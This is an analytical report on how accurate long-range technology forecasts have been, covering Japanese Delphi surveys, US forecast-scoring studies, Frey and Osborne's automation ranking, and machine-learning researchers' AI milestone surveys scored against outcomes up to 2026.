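Three of the surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science, and a different group of experts dated it in each. Their dates differed by three or four years, which gives a rough idea of how imprecise a single forecast year is.

The expected wait hardly changed in surveys from 1977 to 1992, so the predicted date kept moving back. A forecast that recedes like this mostly reflects experts' belief that the problem is important and that no solution is in sight. It is still unclear whether the event is late or will never happen in the form predicted. In 2018 American regulators approved apalutamide, a drug that delays metastasis in one type of prostate cancer, which a generous panel might count as partial success.

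Cloning, by contrast, arrived earlier than forecast. Experts in the 1971 survey predicted that scientists would be able to reproduce laboratory animals from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, by 2000. Researchers announced Dolly the sheep, a clone made from such a cell, in February 1997, so the signed error is about −3 years. Just before that announcement, experts in the 1997 survey had forecast the cloning of livestock from somatic cells for 2015. Measured against Dolly, the newer forecast was 18 years too late, even though the experts had 26 more years of research to draw on. The comparison is a little harsh because the Japanese wording referred to practical use, which a single cloned sheep does not demonstrate.

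In the Japanese original, Yokoo warns against giving the 2000 forecast much credit and says it should be read only as a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. Yokoo also uses the case to show a general weakness of Delphi surveys, that the median hides the views of a farsighted minority. If 20% of respondents had seen a breakthrough coming, the published year would hardly have changed.

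Other biology topics besides cloning also arrived early. The 1992 survey had 46 life science topics with forecast dates of 2010 or later, and by the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them had come true at least in part. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo also lists 13 topics from 1992 that arrived more than five years ahead of schedule, including space tourism and artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes. All 13 were graded as only partly realized, so many of these technologies may have started early without being finished early.

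### Did the experts get the order right?

The panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say in which year something came true. Their grades are therefore not enough to calculate the average signed error or a rank correlation. But NISTEP's 1997 report allows a rougher test of order, since it groups the 1971 topics by forecast date and gives the share of each group that had come true by 1996.

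| Forecast date | Topics | Fully realized | At least partially realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 or earlier | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

If one topic is picked at random from the 1981–1985 group and another from the 1991–1995 group, there is about a 49% chance (0.76 × 0.65) that only the first had arrived by 1996, at least in part, and about an 8% chance (0.24 × 0.35) that only the second had. So when just one of the two had arrived, about six times out of seven it was the one the experts expected first. Counting only full realization gives the same result. For the neighboring groups of 1981–1985 and 1986–1990, the figure drops to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

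The experts of 1971 predicted the order in which technologies would arrive fairly well when their forecast dates were about ten years apart, and less well when the dates were five years apart. Some of the ordering was easy, because some technologies must have been nearly ready in 1971. The dates themselves were much less reliable. Nearly a quarter of the topics expected by 1985 had not arrived even in part by 1996.

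Respondents could also answer that a topic would never come true. In the 1971 survey, at least 30% of respondents gave this answer for 72 topics. Of those topics, 81% were still unrealized in 1996, compared with 42% of all topics. Many of them probably also had late forecast dates, so the gap exaggerates how well the experts could identify topics that would never come true.

### The 2023 evaluation and the missing AI topics

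In *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, Kuroki and Yokoo (2023) checked for NISTEP what had become of the surveys' topics after 20 years. NISTEP also commissioned the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which covered the surveys of the 1990s and 2001. The study's researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. They then asked a network of experts about topics this evidence could not settle, and decided the final grades through meetings and interviews. About 70% of 1,596 topics had come true at least in part.

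That total includes 147 topics from the 1992 survey that earlier panels had marked as failures. Depending on how many of these have since succeeded, the rate for the remaining topics is between about 67% and 77%. The result is again close to 70%. This may be because the committees, which decide how ambitious the topics are, kept choosing a similar mix of safe and difficult ones, so it doesn't necessarily mean that experts forecast equally well in every decade.

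The success rate also leaves out whatever the committees did not ask about. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, but only one in 2005 and none in 2010, even though the 2010 survey was meant to cover the three decades up to 2040. The number then rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Their search used only two terms, so it will miss topics that describe AI in other words. Even so, the count follows the field's popularity, with a delay of a few years while the committees prepare their lists.

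## Forecast databases that separate whether from when

The Japanese grades and the main result of an older American study show whether forecasts came true, but not when. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were "in the process of fulfilment". That count combines forecasts that had already come true with others that were, at best, late.

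Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so forecasters could not have improved much just by being conservative. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is unsurprising, because a forecast that cars will empty the city centers is right only if the cars arrive and people then use them as expected.

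### Scoring one forecast in four ways

In 2011 and 2012 the Tauri Group, a consulting firm in Virginia, built databases that recorded both whether and when. Its client was the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. The firm later became Bryce Space and Technology, and repeated the exercise for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, describes the procedure:

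1. Analysts extract each forecast that names an event and a period. They note its field, its horizon (how many years ahead it looks) and the method behind it, such as expert opinion, a numerical trend or a computer model.
2. They turn vague words into numbers with a fixed dictionary. A "few" years means three, for example, and "significant" growth means more than 15%. They treat "will" and "likely" as the same prediction, and drop anything that only "may" happen.
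3. Researchers look for evidence that the event happened, and in which year, from two independent sources where possible. A senior analyst checks the result.
4. They score the forecast on realization, success, signed error and absolute error.

A forecast counts as realized if the event has happened, whatever the date, and as successful if it happened no more than 30% of the forecast interval before or after the forecast year. The signed error is negative when the event happens earlier than forecast, and the absolute error ignores the sign.

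Suppose someone in 1990 forecast an event for 2000. The interval is ten years and 30% of that is three years, so the forecast counts as a success if the event happened in any year from 1997 to 2003.

| The event happens in | Realized | Success | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | yes | no | −6 | 6 |
| 1998 | yes | yes | −2 | 2 |
| 2005 | yes | no | +5 | 5 |
| never | no | no | none | none |

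A success rate alone would count all three forecasts equally as failures, whether the event happened in 1994, in 2005 or never. The realization score separates the event that never happened from the two that happened at the wrong time.

If a forecast gives its own range of years, the analysts use that range. Otherwise they allow 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side, which is about seven months for a two-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one.

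### Are experts better at whether and trends better at when?

Fye and colleagues published the results of the first Tauri study, which had 310 verified forecasts according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They tested nine attributes of a forecast, including its field, its country of origin and the maturity of the technology. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They found that experts did best at naming events that went on to happen, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates.

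New Space Economy plausibly suggests that this is because experts know which technical goals are feasible and which organizations are pursuing them, while the date also depends on financing, procurement and adoption. A trend in cost or performance reflects how quickly people have dealt with such obstacles so far, even if the forecaster knows nothing about them.

But the two methods may also have faced different questions. Extrapolating a trend requires a quantity that people have measured for some time, whereas experts can give an opinion on inventions that have no history. Dates may be easier to predict when such measurements exist. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that in such studies generally, it is hard to know what made one set of forecasts more accurate without randomly assigning methods to questions or using some equally good design.

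The 2018 study provides a second check on the finding. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose the source documents, of which 16 were usable, including Kahn and Wiener's book. Bryce's analysts extracted 769 forecasts, considered 761 specific enough to assess, and verified 435. They excluded 12 with errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistical tests. The percentages below are calculated from Mullins's counts for the five main methods.

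| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Success within 30% | Mean absolute error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 |

Forecasts based on numerical trends again did well on dates, though those based on models had a slightly smaller average error. Expert forecasts were the least accurate on dates and on whether the event happened, which is the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found.

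However, 60 of the 61 verified expert forecasts came from a single document, a RAND study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published in 1964. Its predictions for 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The table therefore mostly compares one panel's forecasts from the early 1960s with those in later documents by other people. The numerical trends have a similar weakness because they came from only three documents, including a United Nations forecast of urban and rural population.

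Mullins also concluded that all the methods beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. This doesn't follow for the experts, who succeeded 17% of the time. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and tested for evidence against that assumption. With only 58 expert forecasts, there wasn't enough evidence to reject it, but that doesn't show that the experts were better than guessing.

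### Delphi surveys that asked both questions

The psychologist Frederick Parenté ran two surveys in the 1980s that are better suited to testing experts, because the list of possible events was fixed in advance and included some that the experts did not expect. The first, in 1981, covered 18 possible developments in mental health care. The respondents expected nine of them to occur and the other nine not to. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right by 2011. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

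In the second survey, 50 licensed professionals estimated in 1987 how likely each of 31 scenarios was and when it would happen. The scenarios were about cognitive rehabilitation, the treatment of thinking and memory problems after brain injury. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, found the estimates about 80% accurate on whether the events occurred, with a significant bias toward expecting events that did not happen. The professionals' dates were accurate to within one to five years.

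This supports the idea that experts can be fairly good at predicting whether something will happen, and suggests that they have some ability to predict when. The evidence on dates is weaker. Finley and Parente got the "actual" dates by polling 12 other professionals, most of whom had practiced during the period, so those dates depend partly on memory. The respondents were also forecasting changes in their own profession, whose members help decide which treatments become common. Physicists forecasting fusion power have much less control over the outcome.

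### Most of the misses had not happened at all

The failures in Mullins's data fall roughly into the two kinds of error. Of the 435 verified forecasts, 152 succeeded, 96 described events that happened outside the permitted period, and 187 described events that had not happened. The 96 include the 12 forecasts with very large errors, all of which had come true at some point. So about two-thirds of the failures were forecasts of events that had not happened, and the rest were wrong only about timing.

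Forecasts due in 2000 were common in these documents, and the researchers could check the following 18 years for a late arrival. Many of the 187 are therefore probably errors of direction. But the figure is not an estimate of how many predicted technologies never arrive, because only 128 of the forecasts were about technology. One of the others predicted that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000, and a forecast like that can't come true late. The researchers also did not look for a later date when a forecast that an existing state of affairs would continue turned out to be wrong.

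Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events were about as likely to come early as late. This holds only among the predictions that came true, because a signed error can't be calculated until the event happens. If any of the 187 events with missing dates do happen, nearly all of them will be late. Taken as a whole, the forecasts therefore included too many events and placed them too early.

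Open Philanthropy objects that Mullins measured errors as if every forecast were a claim about when something would first happen, although many were claims about what the world would be like in a given year. A 1975 forecast, for example, described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the analysts marked the forecast wrong by 13 years, though it could have counted as a correct description of 1985.

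A 1978 forecast had a similar problem. It said 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the analysts scored the forecast by the year the share reached 55%, which was 1985, just outside the permitted period. Other forecasts, such as one that fusion would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000, have no natural date, and the analysts gave many of these an error of zero.

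Some of the largest errors probably come from analysts misreading the forecast. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, which gives a signed error of −42 years. The forecasters surely knew about bazookas and meant something else. Mullins excluded 12 forecasts for very large errors. By the analysts' dating, five of them describe events that had already happened when the forecast was made.

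### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38% or 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. Mullins found no such decline, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for those of more than 20 years.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they covered different time horizons. The 2018 study had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so both results could be right if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off.

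The 30% rule also makes long forecasts easier to get right. Mullins modeled random guessing by assuming that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years. The permitted period for a ten-year forecast covers seven of those years, so a guess has a 12% chance of success. For a thirty-year forecast, it covers 19 years, which raises the chance to 32%. The real forecasters did nearly three times as well as guessing at ten years, but their 36% success rate beyond 20 years is not much better than guessing. Open Philanthropy finds this model of guessing unconvincing, and it is crude, but any reasonable version would give a guess a higher chance when the permitted period is longer, so forecasters could lose much of their skill at longer ranges and still keep the same success rate.

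This still doesn't explain why long forecasts did so much worse in the earlier study, which used the same rule. The choice of documents is a likelier cause than the mix of subjects, since the 2018 study's technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. Open Philanthropy looked for forecasters who had put in substantial effort and were writing for a serious audience, such as a government agency. Two of the documents were by NASA, and 34 of their 65 verified forecasts succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, the remaining technology forecasts succeeded only about 13 times out of 63, or 21%, which is much closer to the earlier result. NASA was also partly predicting its own programs, an advantage Japan's space forecasters had too.

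Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of the widening target. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to put probabilities on such questions, for example whether a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. According to figures Open Philanthropy quotes from Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one to two years ahead and 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones also fell slightly. These horizons are too short to show how accurate forecasts are beyond ten years, and politics may differ from technology.

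The 2018 results also varied by subject. Forecasts succeeded 41% of the time in demographics, 40% in natural resources, 37% in technology, 31% in energy and about 30% in the environment. Economic forecasts succeeded only 18% of the time, significantly less often than those in demographics or natural resources. Just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods, so it is unclear how much of the low success rate is because the economy is harder to forecast.

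### The forecasts that nobody could check

The analysts dropped very few of the 769 forecasts for being vague, but they left 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts unverified because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. In the larger 2012 study, the Tauri Group verified 1,055 of 2,092 forecasts, or about half.

The success rate among verified forecasts in the 2018 study was 35%. Counting every unverified forecast as a failure would lower the overall rate to 20%, and counting every one as a success would raise it to 63%. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is much wider than the differences between most of the methods.

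The true rate is probably below 35%, because failed forecasts are harder to confirm and so would drop out more often than successful ones. An invention that arrives leaves product announcements and news reports, but a researcher who finds none can't be sure that it never arrived. However, forecasts that went unchecked only for lack of time may have been no worse than the rest.

This kind of loss could also affect the comparison between experts and trends. A trend forecast usually concerns a published number, so researchers can check it whether it succeeded or failed. An expert's prediction of a new device may be easy to check only if somebody built the device. Leaving out the failures that can't be checked would make experts look better at predicting whether things happen, which could explain some of the advantage that Fye and colleagues found. Comparing the methods only on questions that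 researchers can check regardless of the outcome would remove this bias.

Some of the verified forecasts were still vague. The analysts rated 41% of them as having needed a moderate amount of interpretation or a lot. A few precise forecasts were also hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the researchers found disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

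### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, report much higher accuracy at long horizons. They collected 81 forecasts of ground warfare technology for about 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defense analyst, the findings of an Army study group, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer.

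Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in 2018, two years before most of them were due. A forecast counted as true if somebody in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide deployment because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. Most grades were 0 or 1, but judges could give partial credit of about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Four to ten judges assessed each forecast. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

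The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. Those about physical effects, such as guns, armor and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant and resembles the lead that computing and communication had on Albright's panel. Within the physical group, forecasts about weapons that fire at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50.

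Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts. Most of the gap could come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near a particular date, while the Army judges asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so a device that appeared in 1999 counted. One working prototype anywhere in the developed world was enough. The 0.76 is closer to a realization rate with a deadline, and is weak evidence of how well the forecasters could date an invention.

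Some of the forecasts were also easy. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, which was already true of a missile the US Air Force had in service in the early 1990s. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed the authors' qualifications. When an author wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, they recorded a forecast that it would be available. This could make the authors seem more or less accurate, depending on how many of those possibilities came true.

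A few of the 81 forecasts contradict each other. Two authors expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third said laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Authors also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. A reader in 2000 deciding which of these weapons to prepare for would have had to choose which author to believe, and the average score does not help with that choice.

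Kott and Perconti also checked whether each forecast pointed toward a promising area of research, even if the predicted system did not yet exist. By this looser standard, 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, were right. But they did not try to count the important military technologies that none of the forecasts had mentioned. They call this a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of grading, because a country that overlooks a critical technology may not learn of it until an enemy has it.

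## Which tasks machines were expected to take first

Two well-known forecasts ranked human work, directly or indirectly, by how soon machines would be able to do it. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. By December 2026 enough had happened to check much of both rankings.

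### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, are best known for estimating that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. The ranking behind that number says more about order. They built it in three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. They labeled an occupation 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt confident about.
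2. For all 702 occupations, they collected nine O\*NET scores for things that machines did badly.
3. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labels and used it to give every occupation a probability of automation.

The nine scores represented three "engineering bottlenecks". Perception and manipulation covered finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Creative intelligence covered originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Social intelligence covered social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

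From an occupation's nine scores the classifier works out a single number, *f*, and converts it into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives 50%, and an *f* of 3 gives about 95%. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. This means the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but it is not evidence that they were right about the future, because there were no outcomes yet to test them against.

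Frey and Osborne wrote that their probabilities of automation could serve as "a rough timeline". They expected a first wave of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, to reach most jobs in transport, logistics, office support and factory production. Automation would then level off while engineers struggled with perception and manipulation. A second wave would reach jobs that need creative and social intelligence. They also predicted, more bluntly, that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuasion.

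| Occupation | Probability | Rank, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational therapists | 0.3% | 1 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% | 15 |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 123 |
| Software developers (applications) | 4.2% | 130 |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | 135 |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | 161 |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 293 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | 381 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 431 |
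| Taxi drivers | 89% | 531 |
| Roofers | 90% | 535 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 94% | 592 |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 641 |
| Telemarketers | 99% | 702 |

The jobs ranked safest from automation mostly involve caring for people or supervising them. Read as a timeline, the list implies that machines would roof houses and wait on tables well before they wrote software or did mathematics.

### The bottleneck that hardly counted

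Frey and Osborne wrote that the problems of robotic perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two, but their results barely reflect this. The occupations they rated at high risk of automation needed more manual dexterity on average than the low-risk ones (a score of 36, against 22) and less originality (32, against 51). In effect, they treated originality and social skill as protection against automation, and dexterity as little protection.

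The classifier also contradicted some of Frey and Osborne's own judgments. They had labeled waiters and housekeeping cleaners by hand as not automatable, but the classifier, which they intended partly to correct mistaken labels, gave these jobs 94% and 69% probabilities of automation. Thirteen years later, the hand labels look more accurate.

Frey and Osborne had found that risk fell steeply as wages and education rose. Once language models could write essays and code, other researchers ranked jobs in almost the opposite order. In 2023 a team from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated how much of each job such models could take over. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn't Coming for Everyone's Job After All* reports that 80% of jobs could have some of their tasks automated, about 20% could have half or more automated, and white-collar professionals were more at risk than lower-skilled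 workers.

The New Statesman objected that the newer study relied on the same faulty prediction technique as Frey and Osborne's. The objection has some merit because both rankings rest on judgments about what machines could do, so the reversal is partly a disagreement between two forecasts. The later raters had an advantage, however, because they could try the systems they were rating.

### What Frey and Osborne took back

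Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), and they concede a good deal about two of the three bottlenecks. On social intelligence, they now think that AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, but that in-person contact remains protected. On creativity, they accept that AI can recombine existing ideas, but not that it can make conceptual leaps. They say it might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*. They still consider jobs with complex perception and manipulation, the third bottleneck, relatively safe.

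They also criticize rating a job by the share of its tasks that a machine could do. Electric lights, eventually switched from a substation, made the lamplighter's climbing unnecessary, so nobody had to build a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Counting automatable tasks would have made the job look safe. The same kind of displacement upset many Japanese communications forecasts, and ranking tasks can't predict it.

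In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already close to the limit of what the approach could do, partly because developers were running out of training text. This view soon looked outdated, because within about two years such models were outscoring the best students at competition mathematics.

The original forecast was partly right. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne predicted that warehouses, hospitals and airports would have robots long before homes or offices because they are more orderly, and so far robots have mostly arrived in that order. Taxi driving was also a reasonable candidate for early automation. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, although most taxis still have drivers.

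### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Frey and Osborne attached no dates to their probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many years they were off. That calculation is possible for the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted (21%) replied.

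Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, and at least 24 people considered each of the 32 tasks. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

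The respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. The earliest included beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds (3 years), playing poker well enough to win the World Series (3.6) and folding laundry (5.6). The latest were writing a *New York Times* bestseller (33), matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam (33.8), and doing mathematical research (43.4). The respondents expected mathematical research less than two years before "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

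Survey respondents disagreed widely about dates but mostly agreed about order. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Of the four occupations in the survey, respondents from every region put truck drivers and retail salespeople first, surgeons well after them, and AI researchers last, 80 to 124 years away. The only difference in order was that Asian respondents put retail salespeople very slightly ahead of truck drivers. This agreement makes the order look more reliable than the dates, but respondents could also have made the same mistake.

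### Ten milestones scored

The table compares ten of the forecasts with what had happened by December 2026. The forecast years come from Grace and colleagues and are rounded. The outcomes, signed errors and rank correlation are this report's own.

| Milestone | Forecast | Arrived | Signed error, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | −1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | not yet | +5 or more |
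| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | 2021 | −3 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | not yet | +3 or more |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | −5 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | not yet | not due |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | −25 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | not yet | not due |
| Mathematical research | 2059 | 2026 | −33 |

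Most of the arrival dates are fairly clear. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set in 2020. OpenAI's Codex wrote short Python programs from descriptions in 2021, and ChatGPT was writing school essays by the end of 2022. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90.

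The date for mathematical research is more debatable, because the survey asked for a system that comes up with publishable theorems itself and proves them "routinely and autonomously". The 2026 date is based on results such as OpenAI's claimed AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

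The table omits tasks without a clear outcome. One is Angry Birds, which large laboratories have had little reason to try. Another is translation, whose quality improved too gradually for any single year to stand out.

All six milestones that have arrived came early, by 12 years on average. The four nearest forecasts were off by five years or less and the two furthest by 25 and 33, so moving every forecast 12 years earlier would not have fixed them. Respondents expected the six milestones to arrive over a span of 39 years, but they arrived within seven. They came in almost exactly the predicted order, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.87. Only one of the 15 possible pairs is reversed, Atari and Python, which were less than a year apart in the forecast.

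The survey's predicted order looks much worse when the four milestones that have not yet arrived are included. Each of them will come after the six that have arrived, so the order of those 24 pairs is already known. The survey ordered 12 of them correctly and 12 incorrectly, no better than chance. Across all 39 pairs with a known order, the correlation is 0.33. It would rise to 0.49 if a strict judge decided that mathematical research has not arrived yet.

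The survey was good at ordering tasks that a computer can do by itself, but it often misplaced them relative to tasks that need a body. All four of the missing milestones involve physical work, at least in part. Ten milestones picked with hindsight are a small sample, and a different ten would give somewhat different numbers. But the pattern doesn't depend on one or two odd cases, since laundry accounts for five of the 12 reversed pairs, LEGO for four, retail sales for two and surgery for one.

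### How later surveys moved the same tasks

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers were asked about many of these tasks again. Three years after the first survey, they still expected AI to fold laundry long before it could match the best Putnam entrants. One group of 27 respondents gave AI a median 5% chance of matching those entrants within ten years, and it did so in six. Another group of 16 gave folding laundry a median 55% chance in the same period.

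The survey of late 2023 was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people with working email addresses (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2023 results with those of a similar survey a year earlier. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier.

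Compared with 2016, the changes for single tasks are larger:

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2022 | by 2033 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | by 2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | by 2033 |
| Mathematical research | 2059 | 2045 |

"By 2033" means that the forecast fell within the next ten years, since Grace and colleagues give exact figures in their text only for the slowest tasks. The laundry forecast must have moved at least a year later, because 2022 had already passed. The Putnam forecast moved at least 17 years earlier. The gap between the two shrank from 28 years in 2016 to less than ten, so researchers had corrected much of the mistake before the outcome was known.

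Respondents to the 2023 survey still expected machines to wire houses before they could do advanced mathematics. Among the tasks new to that survey, they expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, prove theorems for top journals in 22 and solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture three years after the survey, while electricians still wire new houses. The survey also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, and respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics.

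### Moravec's paradox

The usual explanation for this kind of reversal predates both forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, making these skills so efficient that people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels difficult because humans are not especially good at it.

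The paradox would have worked well as a forecasting rule. If a forecaster in 2016 had kept the survey's order but moved every task that needs a body after every task that doesn't, 38 of the 39 pairs would have been right, instead of 26. It also counts in the rule's favor that it was published long before the results. However, it doesn't predict dates or the order within each group.

The paradox's claim about perception has held up less well than its claim about movement. OpenAI's Whisper model came close to human accuracy at transcribing English speech in 2022, two years ahead of the survey's forecast for speech in noisy places and varied accents. Most of the remaining difficulty is in acting on the physical world, especially handling objects that bend or vary in shape.

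Robots may be late for at least two other reasons. The first is a lack of data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of what people do with their hands. The second, which Frey and Osborne emphasize, is that robots' mistakes can be more dangerous. A chatbot that invents a reference does little harm, but a self-driving car that fails to detect an obstacle can kill someone. On this view, robots may be more capable than their limited use suggests.

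### Robots in 2026

Two results from November 2026 help to separate these explanations. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Google DeepMind calls it a proof of concept. The result would have been remarkable in 2016, and it shows that machines can now handle real objects outside a laboratory. But a production line is orderly, much like the warehouses that Frey and Osborne expected robots to enter first. Failing one attempt in 25 would also interrupt a busy line frequently.

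The other result comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Fear of accidents doesn't explain the 39 failures, because nothing can be damaged in a simulation.

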